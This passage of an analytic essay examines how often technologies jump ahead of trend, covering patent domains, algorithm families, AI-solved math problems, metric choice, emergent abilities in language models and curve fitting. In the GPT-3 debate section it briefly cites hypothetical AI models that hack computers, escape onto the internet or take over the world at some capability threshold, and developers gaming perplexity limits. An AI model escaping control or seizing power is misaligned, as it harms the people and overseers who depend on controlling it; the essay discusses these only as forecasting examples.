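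The domains would therefore make a good sampling frame, but nobody can yet count jumps in them. Singh and colleagues report reliable measurements of performance over time for only a little more than 30 domains, which contain less than 15 percent of the patents. For the rest, they estimated a rate of improvement from how central a domain's patents are in the patent citation network, a method they had tested on the measured domains. The estimates run from 1.9 percent a year, for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, to 228.8 percent, for managing networks of client and server computers. The method assumes exponential growth at a constant rate in each domain, so it can't reveal jumps. The researchers cite evidence that actual performance fluctuates randomly around the exponential curve, which means jumps are possible but doesn't show how many there were.

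Anyone who sampled these domains would also have to decide how to weight them. The 50 largest, 20 fastest and 20 slowest make up about 5 percent of the domains but contain over 40 percent of the patents. Giving every domain the same chance of being drawn would mostly select small ones.

The mix of fast and slow domains would also affect the result, because AI Impacts measures jumps in years of past progress. In a domain that improves by 1.9 percent a year, a 23 percent rise in a single year is enough for a ten-year discontinuity, while a domain that improves by 228.8 percent a year would need a nearly half a million-fold rise in that time. A sample with many slow domains would therefore probably contain more discontinuities, even if its inventions were no more impressive. A sampling frame of US patents also contains no pyramids and presumably few secret weapons, so it could not be used to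 check several of the survey's ten events.

### Algorithm families

Sherry and Thompson's algorithms come closer to giving an actual rate of jumps. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into families, such as 18 methods for sorting a list by comparing its items. Families, like metrics, can be split without limit, so Sherry and Thompson left the choice of families to textbook authors. They identified 11 subfields of computer science from the courses of 20 leading universities, and for each subfield they took one textbook per decade since the 1960s where one existed. The 57 textbooks gave them 113 families.

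They counted an algorithm as an improvement if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the input. A simple way of sorting a list of *n* items takes about *n*² steps, and a better one takes about *n* log *n*. For a million items, the simple way takes about a trillion steps and the better one about 20 million.

Sherry and Thompson found that just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by an average of more than 1,000 percent a year. The 113 families had only 163 improvements, or 1.44 each, and Sherry and Thompson contrast these large, infrequent steps with the smooth improvement of hardware. The problem of arranging a search tree optimally is typical of the extreme cases. The number of steps in the obvious method grows exponentially with the size of the tree, which makes it impractical for even moderately large trees.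 In 1971 Donald Knuth reduced the growth to the cube of the size, Hu and Tucker reduced it to nearly linear in the same year, and nobody has found a better exact method since. In such a family, an average of over 1,000 percent a year comes from one or two enormous improvements averaged over decades. The 14 percent is therefore a rough estimate of the share of families that have ever had an improvement that large.

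*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace 2013), an earlier and smaller study, instead found mostly incremental improvements in six areas of algorithm research, forming a fairly smooth curve on a scale of years. The small sample may explain some of the disagreement, since Sherry and Thompson's four illustrated families alone differ by orders of magnitude, but the choice of metric may explain more. Grace tracked gains on particular tasks, where many small refinements can add up, whereas Sherry and Thompson counted only changes in how the number of steps grows with problem size.

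Sherry and Thompson also calculated yearly probabilities by dividing the number of families that moved from one class of growth to another each year by the number that could have done so. From 1940 to 2019, a family whose best algorithm took on the order of *n*³ steps had on average a 1.55 percent chance per year of moving to *n*², or about 14 percent over a decade. With a million items of input, that move cuts the work by a factor of a million. The yearly figure is a proper base rate, with a defined event, a list of cases and a count of the years in which nothing happened. A forecast made today should probably use a lower rate, because improvements have become rarer since the 1970s, when 34 percent of the existing families improved within the decade. Some families may already have the best algorithm that is mathematically possible.

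These leaps don't translate directly into AI Impacts' discontinuities. The first algorithm in a family is often a brute-force method, and AI Impacts doesn't score a record with fewer than two predecessors. It would therefore exclude the first improvement in each family, more than 50 of the 163. Most of the rest would have very little earlier trend to be compared with. The size of a leap also depends on the size of the problem. Improvements in nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item most similar to a given one, amount to a factor of 15 for a hundred items and about 4 million for a hundred million items.

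The frame may also be slightly biased towards jumps, since a textbook author might include a problem because someone found a brilliant way to solve it. Sherry and Thompson used textbooks from every decade, which helps because an author in the 1960s could not know which problems would see a breakthrough in the 1980s.

### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, so it is easy to count both those that get solved and those that don't. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most discussed, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of results from AI. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

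A ranking by mentions is independent of the outcome only if the mentions date from before the wave. If later mentions were included, papers about a solution would raise the solved problem's rank, and the list would contain too many solved problems. This might account for a few of the 32, but it could hardly explain most of an increase from four in the best earlier year to 32 in six months.

Fixing the ranking in advance removes the difficulty for later results. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses language models to compare pairs of problems by importance, and each edition's ranks stay fixed after a problem is solved. The list has some near-duplicates, because a special case or generalisation gets its own place if it is important enough. One proof can therefore settle several entries, much as the Pyramid of Djoser broke several height records.

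On 6 October 2026, the date of the current edition, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 90 of the 500 among them. It also gives a more useful denominator, the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI posed to its model, of which the 372 are about 9 percent. The release classes 63 percent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 percent of those posed. An earlier OpenAI announcement had given a rate of 45 percent. Leech and colleagues describe the 4,000 as major open problems, but OpenAI chose them, so its success rate may not hold for mathematics in general.

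The problems that Paul Erdős posed are a better sampling frame in this respect, since he died in 1996 and could not have chosen them for what happened in the 2020s. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, but the dates on which their status changes there can mislead. In 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, 111 of the problems changed from "open" to "solved", although some had been solved years earlier without the site recording it (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Bloom also kept adding problems, so the denominator kept changing.

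Whether the recent wave is a discontinuity depends on whether its solutions are counted together or separately. Fewer than 32 of the top 100 were solved in the 34 years to 2025, so each solution represents a little over a year of progress at the old pace. Counted together, 32 solutions in six months put mathematics at least 33 years ahead of the trend, which is a moderate discontinuity. Counted separately, no solution comes near the ten years of progress needed for a discontinuity, and the wave is only a change of pace.

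### How the samples compare

The table shows what each study drew its cases from and what it counted.

| Study | Frame | Unit | Definition of a jump | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere | 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list | Technology | A "big" discontinuity, in one person's judgement | 12 of 50 (24%), reduced to 4 (8%) for large and robust |
| M'Hamdi and Jeong | 204 component measures, screened from 907 | Measure and year | Frontier rises by over 26% between observed years | 270 of 2,449 (11%) |
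| Singh and colleagues | 1,757 patent domains | Domain | None; assumes constant growth | No count of jumps |
| Sherry and Thompson | 113 algorithm families from 57 textbooks | Family | Average improvement above 1,000% a year | 14% |
| Sherry and Thompson | The same families | Family and year | Steps fall from order *n*³ to *n*² | 1.55% a year |
| djbinder | 100 most-discussed open problems | Problem | Resolved within six months | 32 of 100 |
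| Leech and colleagues | About 4,000 problems posed by OpenAI | Problem | Solved at least in part | 372 (9%) |

Only Sempere's sample and the 14 percent figure for algorithm families address how many technologies ever make a very large jump. Both results are below the survey's 32 percent, as one would expect if AI Impacts' search for jumps had raised that figure. They are weak evidence that it did, because Sempere used his own judgement and the algorithm figure measures something else.

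A stronger test would be to draw patent domains at random, choose a metric for each before looking at its history, and apply AI Impacts' formula to the records. But a random draw of 50 domains would include, on average, only about one for which anyone has already measured performance over time.

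## Choosing the metric after seeing the jump

To test how often metrics jump, a researcher would have to choose each metric before looking at its history. Someone who looks first will usually find several reasonable ways to measure the same technology, and may be tempted to keep the one that shows something interesting. Statisticians use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for choices like this, where every option is defensible and the one the researcher picks after seeing the data changes the result. The choice needn't be dishonest. A person who has read that nuclear weapons transformed warfare will naturally plot explosive energy per kilogram, because that metric shows the transformation. The plot is accurate, but it is poor evidence of how often metrics chosen for other reasons jump.

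### How extra metrics raise the chance of a jump

Suppose a technology has *k* metrics, each with a probability *p* of containing a jump, and that a jump in one makes a jump in another neither more nor less likely. The chance that none of them jumps is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times, so:

chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each metric independently has a 5 percent chance of showing a jump, the chance that at least one does is 40 percent with ten metrics and 64 percent with twenty. A researcher who always reported the metric with the largest jump out of twenty would find jumps in nearly two-thirds of technologies, even though only 5 percent of all metrics have one.

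Real metrics are rarely independent. If all ten metrics always jump together, they act as a single metric, and the chance of at least one jump stays at 5 percent. Suppose instead that half of each metric's 5 percent comes from breakthroughs that move all ten at once, and the rest from causes that affect only that metric. The chance is then about 25 percent. Designers often improve one measure by accepting a worse result on another, and this negative correlation can raise the chance above its value for independent metrics. If no two of the ten metrics ever jumped together, the chance would be 50 percent.

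In all these cases, an average of 0.5 of the ten metrics jump. Correlation therefore changes how much a researcher can gain by picking the best metric, but not the average share of metrics that jump.

The formula also shows roughly how much metric choice could have inflated the survey's 32 percent. If the researchers had in effect kept the jumpier of two independent metrics for every trend, a true rate of 18 percent would have produced that figure, or 9 percent if they had kept the jumpiest of four. They were not that selective, since they also published smooth metrics for technologies they had suspected of jumping, such as deaths from syphilis around the arrival of penicillin. But AI Impacts followed no formal procedure for picking its cases, so the number of alternatives it passed over is unknown.

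### Three jumps measured in other ways

Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per unit of weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* also examines the cost of energy, in 2014 dollars. An early bomb cost about $335 million to make and released as much energy as 20,000 tons of TNT, which comes to $16,800 per ton. The figure rises to $111,000 per ton if development costs are included and the total is spread over the nine bombs built by 1946. TNT had cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, and enough ammonium nitrate to release the same energy had cost about $5,600.

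On these figures, nuclear explosions were at first more expensive than conventional ones. The comparison overstates their relative cost, because the conventional prices cover only the explosive filling while the nuclear ones cover the whole bomb. AI Impacts found no long series of explosive prices, so it could not calculate a discontinuity in cost. The evidence therefore shows no obvious leap in cost, but it doesn't establish that cost changed smoothly.

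Energy per dollar is also only a stand-in for what an air force wants. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, suggests that destruction per dollar would be closer, and the effect on the chance of winning the war closer still. Moving towards these measures could make the jump smaller or larger. The radius of a blast grows only with the cube root of its energy, so 20,000 one-ton bombs, well spread out, would wreck about 27 times the area that one 20,000-ton bomb would (ignoring fire and radiation). But planes that carried ten tons each would have to make 2,000 flights to drop them. Grace notes that planes and crews appear to cost much more than the bombs, so the cost of delivering an explosion may have fallen more abruptly than the cost of the explosive.

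The size of the jump for the first transatlantic telegraph depends on the length of the message. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message, a length it chose "somewhat arbitrarily", and found that the 1858 cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. The cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and Grace calculates that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. At six words an hour, 1,400 words take nine and a half days. A 25-word message, roughly 140 characters, would take four hours and so arrive more than 50 times as fast as by ship. A 98-word message would arrive about 14 times as fast, and a 700-word message only twice as fast.

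A researcher interested in the capacity of communication lines would have seen no jump. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the amount of information a line can carry by the distance it can carry it, and finds no discontinuity from 1840 to 2015. The page contains some uncorrected errors, which AI Impacts thinks are unlikely to affect this conclusion. Someone interested in dependable service would have put the whole jump in 1866, because the first cable failed within weeks and its replacement took eight years. None of these metrics is wrong. The 140-character metric describes real progress for merchants and governments, who had good reasons to care about short messages, but it is a rather poor measure of progress in communication generally.

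The Paris Gun, which was 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude, is a weaker case because its builders were not aiming for altitude. The gun fired a shell weighing about 106 kilograms a distance of 130 kilometres, and a shell has to go very high to travel that far. Its purpose was to frighten the people of Paris. It was a poor weapon, with a small payload, a barrel that wore out quickly, and too little accuracy to hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. If so, the jump happened when it did more because the German army's aims changed than because engineering improved.

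According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018), German weapons appear to have set all the altitude records between the balloons of the 1800s and the space rockets of the 1950s. The German army took up long-range rockets partly because the Treaty of Versailles had banned the Paris Gun.

For comparison, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) counts only heights that a person reached. After 1803, the altitude of objects had four discontinuities, while the altitude of people had one, Yuri Gagarin's flight in 1961, which was 23 years ahead of the previous trend. Balloonists and pilots often pursued height for its own sake, so the contrast fits the idea that deliberate pursuit makes progress smoother. But this is only one pair of metrics, and part of the difference is automatic, because artillery shells count toward the record for objects but cannot carry people.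 The manned record was not among the survey's 38 trends. Adding it would lower the share with a large robust discontinuity from 12 in 38 to 12 in 39, or 31 percent.

### Jumps by type of metric

Ship size and the Paris Gun's altitude suggest that jumps are most common in qualities that are not the main point of a technology. The survey's results seem to support this, since its 16 product features averaged 4.6 discontinuities each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22 trends. AI Impacts gives a fuller breakdown. It defines a technical feature as a scientific quantity, such as the brightness of a light source, and a performance measure as one that roughly captures the purpose of a product.

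| Type of metric | Trends | Discontinuities | Average per trend | Trends with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 81% |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 50% |
| Product performance | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 33% |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 13% |

Part of the gap probably comes from the search for jumps, which may have favoured product features. But one suspected jump is enough to get a trend into the survey, and most product features had several. If we assume that just one discontinuity got each trend that had any into the survey, and exclude it, the product features still have 60 discontinuities, or 3.8 each, and the other 22 trends have eight, or 0.4 each. The relative gap is then larger, which is hard to explain by selection alone, although a metric that jumps often is also more likely to be noticed.

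Near-duplicate trends don't explain it either. The four trends in structure height contribute 25 of the 73 discontinuities, but the other 12 product features still average four each. The length of the record could matter more, since a trend covering thousands of years has had more chances to jump than one covering a few decades.

If the difference is real, a likelier explanation than people simply neglecting features is that they can often choose how big to make an object. A builder who wants a much bigger ship can often get one by spending much more money, and Grace could find no reason for the *Great Eastern* except that its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. Nobody can decide in the same way to raise the temperature at which materials superconduct. The survey's trends in object size averaged over five discontinuities each, which fits this explanation. Technical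 features averaged only one each, although they are also not the main point of most of the work on them, so neglect alone does not explain the difference.

The low figure for product performance is less secure because it rests on six trends, and AI Impacts investigated one of them, the effectiveness of syphilis treatment, only briefly. So the difference between product features and other metrics is probably real, but the ratio of 4.6 to 0.7 likely exaggerates it. A forecaster interested in a technology's overall performance should expect fewer jumps than in the survey's pooled figures, though six trends are too few to estimate how many fewer.

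### Choosing a smooth metric

A researcher who expects gradual progress can choose a metric just as freely, and can find a suitable one even more easily. If each of ten independent metrics had a 50 percent chance of a jump, at least one would be smooth 99.9 percent of the time. At lower, more realistic rates, a smooth metric is practically certain. Finding one smooth metric behind a sudden event is therefore almost no evidence that the event was gradual.

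Altitude is an extreme example. A shell passes through every height on its way up, so altitude never jumps if it is measured finely enough. To get a meaningful trend, AI Impacts had to treat the greatest height an object reached in a short period as a single record.

In 2021, a dispute about smooth metrics and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, began in the comments on Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). That post is a debate on the forum LessWrong about how suddenly powerful AI will arrive. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects it to come with little warning, while Paul Christiano expects a period of rapid but visible growth first. Matthew Barnett, a commenter, had plotted the perplexity of successive language models on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text for testing them. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts text better. GPT-3 was about one or two years ahead of the trend, far too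 little to count as a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition.

The writer Gwern replied that the plot had nothing to do with why GPT-3 mattered. In the exchange, which continues in *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline*, Gwern argued that nobody could have predicted from perplexity which new abilities would appear, or when. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples, which earlier models mostly could not, and nothing about its perplexity score made this predictable. Gwern imagined a forecaster who is asked at what score a model could hack into computers and escape onto the internet, and who can only extrapolate the perplexity trend. Yudkowsky agreed and added that he worries about milestones like this escape, which have no known position on any smooth curve.

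Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gives a toy case. Suppose perplexity starts at 100 and falls by one each year. The models are useless at 80 but can take over the world at 79. The steady progress in perplexity would not make this jump in capability any less dangerous.

Christiano's best reply was that he did not depend on perplexity. He was willing to make and bet on gradualist forecasts about revenue, jobs or any benchmark Yudkowsky named, and Yudkowsky could propose other measures if he thought these were the wrong ones. A claim that the important things will jump has little content if nobody can name one before it jumps. Barnett likewise found it a bit suspicious that the smooth quantities were easy to measure and the jumpy ones were not. He also cited a paper on a Google chatbot in which perplexity had a highly linear relationship with how sensible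 and specific people found the chatbot's answers.

Barnett did allow that some abilities, such as arithmetic, might appear suddenly while perplexity improved smoothly. Part of the suddenness came from the large step between models. GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as its predecessor GPT-2, so a skill that grew gradually over that range would still have seemed to arrive at once. AI Impacts' formula doesn't help much here, because if earlier models score almost nothing at arithmetic, there is no useful rate of past progress to compare the new model against.

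Either side in this dispute could be accused of choosing its metric in hindsight. Barnett said he often used the Penn Treebank because it had a lot of good data, though he said other tasks gave basically the same picture. Gwern's examples were abilities that had already surprised people. The two were also answering different questions. Barnett was right that GPT-3 was not a discontinuity in perplexity, but as Gwern correctly argued, this did not make its abilities predictable. Predicting them would have required knowing beforehand which scores went with which abilities, and nobody in the exchange could point to a forecast that had used this knowledge.

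### All-or-nothing scores

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) used the term "emergent" for abilities that are absent in small models and appear in larger ones. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these sudden appearances came from the way researchers scored the tests. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains that if the score behaves like *x* to the power *n*, a few widely spaced measurements can make steady growth in *x* look like a leap.

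For example, suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole answer right 0.1 percent of the time. As its accuracy per digit rises to 60, 70, 80 and 90 percent, its score rises to 0.6, 3, 11 and 35 percent. On a test of a hundred questions, models with 50 and 60 percent accuracy per digit could easily both score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly. Scoring each digit separately would show equal steps.

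Schaeffer and colleagues found that some apparent jumps disappeared when they changed the metric or used better statistics. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable measure. Their criterion for an emergent ability required the gap between the best and worst scores to be about a hundred times the median difference. Most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, showed no emergent abilities by this criterion. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the criterion debatable, and a threshold that high would exclude many smaller jumps.

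Wei and colleagues had already tested part of this explanation in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They rescored three BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give partial credit for nearly correct answers. The jumps remained on every metric, and Wei and colleagues concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was "not a complete explanation". Although they rescored only three tasks, the result rules out the claim that all-or-nothing scoring produces every jump.

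Another objection is that some smooth metrics don't measure the ability in question. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) makes this objection with an example that uses the Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated probabilities. On multiple-choice questions with four options, each correct equally often, a model that always puts all its confidence in the first option has an average error of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 25 percent has half that error, 0.75, although neither model has learned anything about the questions. If models learn to hedge like this before they learn to answer, the Brier score will improve steadily through the point where the ability appears.

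Du and colleagues also found that certain abilities appeared only once a model's loss (its error in predicting text during training) had fallen below a particular level, and that the threshold remained under smoother metrics. This supports both Barnett's claim in the GPT-3 dispute that text prediction is informative about abilities and Gwern's claim that you have to find out where the threshold for each ability lies.

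Later work has not settled whether the jumps are produced by the choice of metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* denies that they disappear under other metrics, and cites modular arithmetic and translation into phonetic script among the tasks where they persist. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) argues that whether a jump is real depends on the task, how the model learns and what the metric means. *Agentic Large Language Models*, an overview from October 2026, still describes the suddenness as contested and presents the 2023 argument, which contrasts jumpy accuracy with smooth loss.

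The middle position seems the most reasonable. Whether all-or-nothing scoring is misleading depends on whether a partly correct answer is worth anything. A program with one fatal error may be useless to the person who asked for it, and for that person the jump in usefulness is real. But this work doesn't give a rate of discontinuities, because it measures abilities against model size or loss rather than over time. An ability that appears suddenly at a certain size or loss could still arrive within a year or two of when a forecaster would have expected it.

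### Perplexity as a basis for limits

Perplexity's weaknesses would matter more if companies or governments used it to set limits on AI. Gwern's complaint that it leaves out the abilities people care about would still apply, and developers would have a reason to game it.

Historical metrics are mostly free of such gaming, since people building guns in 1918, for example, weren't trying to influence a later survey of altitude records. But if a company is barred from training a model beyond a certain perplexity, it has a reason to look for gains that perplexity doesn't capture, and the relationship between perplexity and ability will then change. Past data on that relationship would become a worse guide just as people began to rely on it.

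Forecasters also can't count on perplexity to stay smooth. Those who chose it because its trend had been a straight line would have been surprised when the trend accelerated sharply in OpenAI's models in 2026.

### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to choose the metric in advance. Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually did so with the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest of six problems for school students. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be capable of a gold medal by the end of 2025, and Christiano gave 8 percent (Yudkowsky and Christiano). Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in any year's contest up to 2025, and set a rule for deciding which problem was hardest. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five problems, enough for gold. Both failed on the sixth, the hardest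 under Christiano's rule.

The gold medal is modest evidence for Yudkowsky's forecast, favouring it by a factor of at least two. The hardest problem remained unsolved, as Christiano had expected, so two metrics from the same contest, both fixed years ahead, gave different results. Fixing the metrics in advance prevented anyone from choosing them in hindsight, but neither result shows whether there was a discontinuity, because that requires an earlier trend for comparison. Christiano had noted that it was hard to predict from a trendline because theorem-proving had received little investment and had no real benchmarks to extrapolate.

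Choosing metrics in advance also works only for things that someone has thought of. Yudkowsky complained that the right milestones are much harder to name beforehand than afterwards, and a list of metrics from 2018 might well have left out the ability to learn a task from a few examples. For older technologies, a researcher can imitate choosing in advance by taking metrics from what people at the time said they wanted. Shipowners, for instance, might have written in their letters about profit or cost per ton and never mentioned having the largest ship in the world.

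Reporting every plausible metric would remove the bias from choosing one after seeing the jump. As the arithmetic above shows, the average share of metrics that jump is the same however correlated they are, so a full report would give an unbiased rate for the list it covers. But most of the entries would be blank. AI Impacts had productivity figures for only one of its eight cotton-ginning metrics, and no price series for explosives. If a researcher drops the blank entries, the result depends on which metrics have data. Keeping them at least shows how much is missing, and lets readers calculate the rate if all the missing metrics had jumped, or if none had.

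The remaining remedy is to give more weight to metrics that people were trying hard to improve. Grace argues that such metrics are likely to improve more smoothly, because people who care about a measure search for improvements and can usually find plenty of small ones. Christiano makes a similar argument about AI. Features of a technology that nobody is optimising change rapidly all the time, but developers will be working directly on making AI useful, so its usefulness should grow more steadily. He expected fewer surprises like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, once investment in AI became very large.

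The survey's own figures allow a crude version of this weighting. Giving product features zero weight would lower the share of trends with a large discontinuity, robust or not, from 39 percent to 18 percent (4 in 22). This treats all product features as neglected, which some were not, but it suggests that the weighting could matter as much as most of the other choices. Some jumps would remain even so. For example, physicists had been looking for warmer superconductors for decades when the record jumped 140 years ahead of trend in 1987.

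Effort is also hard to define. A few years before the first nuclear weapons, even most physicists did not think them possible, but the United States was soon spending billions on them. Weighting nuclear weapons by the effort spent on them in 1935 would almost exclude them, while using the effort in 1944 would put them near the top of the list. The 1944 figure is a bad choice for testing whether effort makes progress smooth, because the sudden increase in effort helped cause the jump.

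Yudkowsky argues that important inventions often come from small projects at the edge of large fields, such as the Wright brothers' aeroplane. Very little money went into their aeroplane but a great deal went into vehicles in general, so the weight a researcher gives the aeroplane also depends on how broadly they define its field. If Yudkowsky is right, giving neglected metrics a low weight would also discount some of the jumps that mattered most.

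For these reasons, the effort people put into improving a metric is better used as a check than as a correction. A forecaster can choose the metrics that bear on the decision before looking at how they have behaved. Someone worried about AI breaking into computer systems would choose measures of that ability and its cost, even if text prediction has a longer and tidier record. The forecaster can then report all the chosen metrics, including those with no data, and see whether leaving out the ones nobody was trying to improve changes the rate of jumps much.

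## How the fitted trend changes the size of a jump

Two researchers who agree on a metric and every past record can still disagree about the size of a jump, because each has to predict the next record from the earlier ones. They may fit different curves, or fit the same curve to different periods.

### Three curves through the same two points

Suppose the record on some metric is 100 in year 0 and 200 in year 50, and someone then reaches 420 in year 51. A straight line through the first two points gains two units a year, while an exponential curve through them doubles every 50 years. A third option is a hyperbola, which accelerates towards infinity at a finite date. In the simplest kind, one divided by the value falls by the same amount every year. Here it falls from 0.01 to 0.005 in 50 years, so it would reach zero in year 100, when the record would become infinite.

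| Curve | Forecast for year 51 | When the curve reaches 420 | Size of the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 202 | Year 160 | 109 years |
| Exponential | 203 | Year 103 | 52 years |
| Hyperbola | 204 | Year 76 | 25 years |

The forecasts for year 51 are almost identical, so a record of 420 would be about equally surprising under any of them. The jump sizes differ because AI Impacts' formula measures how long the old trend would have taken to reach that record, which depends on the shape of the fitted curve long after the data end.

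All three curves pass through the first two records, so we can't tell from those which curve is right. A record from year 25 would help, because the curves give values of 150, 141 and 133 for that year. But a historical figure could easily be wrong by more than the gaps between these values.

The George Washington Bridge, one of the ten events behind the survey's large robust discontinuities, shows a similar spread. *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020), a short essay on method from AI Impacts, gives the figures. The longest suspension span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, and the new bridge beat that by more than 500 metres in 1931. The jump equals about 130 years of progress on a linear trend, about 54 on an exponential and about 20 on a hyperbola, so the bridge is a large discontinuity only if spans had been growing linearly.

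### Ships that grew along a hyperbola

Ship size is the only case for which AI Impacts published results for a hyperbola as well as its usual curves. *Historic trends in ship size* covers the Royal Navy's largest battleships from 1637 to 1876. It measures them by displacement (the ship's weight) and by an old form of tonnage that estimates cargo capacity from length and width. When both trends were treated as linear until about 1800 and exponential afterwards, tonnage had eleven discontinuities and displacement had six, but neither had any when the trend was a hyperbola.

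The counts vary slightly between AI Impacts' pages. Grace's 2020 summary gives "eight or eleven" instead of six and eleven, and the ship study mentions ten tonnage jumps just above a table that lists eleven. The wiki version of *Historic trends in ship size*, last updated in 2022, still gives six and eleven. Fitting a hyperbola removes all of the jumps, whichever count is used.

The *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had a tonnage of 22,990, about six times that of the navy's largest ship. AI Impacts puts it 416 years ahead of the exponential trend in tonnage and 407 years ahead in displacement. Against hyperbolic trends, its lead falls to 11 years in tonnage and 13 in displacement.

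The hyperbola fitted to ship tonnage reaches infinity in about 1869, so it implies that a ship of any size should exist by then. The 11-year jump in 1858 was therefore the largest that the trend allowed, and a much larger ship launched that year would also have been 11 years early. The limit is even lower for ships launched in the 1860s, so the absence of jumps in that decade is very weak evidence that progress was smooth.

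The hyperbola's success with earlier ships is more informative. On the usual curves, the *Ville de Paris* of 1795 was a jump of 31 years, the *Hibernia* of 1804 a jump of 25 and the *Queen* of 1839 a jump of 41. The hyperbola was still at least 30 years from infinity when the navy acquired these ships, so it could have shown a jump of well over ten years for each, but it shows none that large. AI Impacts also found no dramatically new technology in any of them. They look like ordinary steps in a trend that was speeding up.

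Even so, this is a weak reason to trust the curve in 1858. The researchers chose this hyperbola, in which one divided by the cube of tonnage falls steadily, after seeing that it fit the data. The curve also predicted infinitely large ships, a forecast that was bound to fail and did so almost at once.

The exponential trend also predicted poorly. Other ships surpassed the *Great Eastern* in length in 1899, in gross tonnage in 1901 and in passenger capacity in 1913, 41 to 55 years after its launch. The exponential trend implied a wait of about four centuries. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, Sempere uses the 1899 date to call the ship a discontinuity of about 40 years. His method requires no fitted curve, but nobody could have used it in 1858 because it depends on knowing when the ship was surpassed.

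The size of a jump also depends on the period used to fit the trend. The *Great Eastern*'s jump of 416 years corresponds to past growth of about 0.4 percent a year. Between 1804 and 1852, the navy's largest ships grew by about 0.8 percent a year, and at that pace the *Great Eastern* would have been a little over 200 years early.

Of these figures, 40 years seems to best describe how far ahead the *Great Eastern* was, and it would make the ship a moderate discontinuity. The survey's share of trends with a large robust discontinuity would then fall from 12 in 38 to 10 in 38, or 26 percent.

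### Measuring time or speed

Even fitting a straight line involves a choice, because a researcher can often use either a metric or its reciprocal. Sempere also studied the record time for travelling around the world, which fell from 80 days in 1870 to 21 in 1929, or one day a year. In 1931 an aeroplane cut it to eight days. He calculates that the aeroplane was 11 years ahead of a linear trend in days and 40.5 years ahead of an exponential one.

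If he had measured speed, in trips per day, a linear trend would have put the same flight about 128 years ahead. When travel time falls linearly towards zero, speed rises along a hyperbola, so the two measures can't both follow a linear trend. For any improvement, a linear trend in speed gives a larger jump than a linear trend in time. AI Impacts measured Atlantic crossings by speed, in knots, which tends to make the jumps larger wherever it judged the trend to be linear.

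An exponential trend gives the same jump size whether progress is measured as time or as speed. This is a good reason to prefer exponentials when neither curve clearly fits the data better.

### How AI Impacts fitted its trends

AI Impacts leans towards exponentials in ambiguous cases. Its researchers assumed that a trend was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and did not usually look for a better curve. They usually treated trends that did not bend upwards as linear. Limiting the shapes this way makes the 38 trends easier to compare and gives the researchers less freedom to choose a curve that produces or removes a jump. However, a trend such as ship size can show many jumps simply because it grows faster than exponentially.

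Because the researchers averaged the past rate from first point to last, and started a new trend after two fast records in a row, an early jump can make later ones shrink or disappear. The invented series shows how much these rules matter. Suppose the record goes from 200 to 420 in year 51, then to 640 in year 52 and 860 in year 53, a gain of 220 each time. On a linear trend:

- The first gain is a jump of 109 years, because the past rate was two units a year.
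- The second is a jump of 34 years, because the first has raised the average since year 0 to about 6.3 units a year.
- The third is no jump at all, because a new trend has begun and its pace is 220 units a year.

This is a reasonable way to imitate a forecaster who learns from experience, but it makes the number of jumps depend on how quickly the researcher assumes people would have noticed the new pace.

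The number of discontinuities in the land speed record depends on whether its history is treated as one linear trend or several. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds none when it uses a single trend. When it uses several, it finds four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years, all from jet-powered vehicles.

Just before the second jet-powered record-holder appeared in 1964, the record had been rising by 1.8 miles an hour each year. At that pace, a gain of about 20 miles an hour within a year was enough for a ten-year discontinuity. The record then rose by 164 miles an hour per year through 1965. If a researcher had used that rate as the new baseline, the same size of discontinuity a year later would have required a gain of about 1,800 miles an hour.

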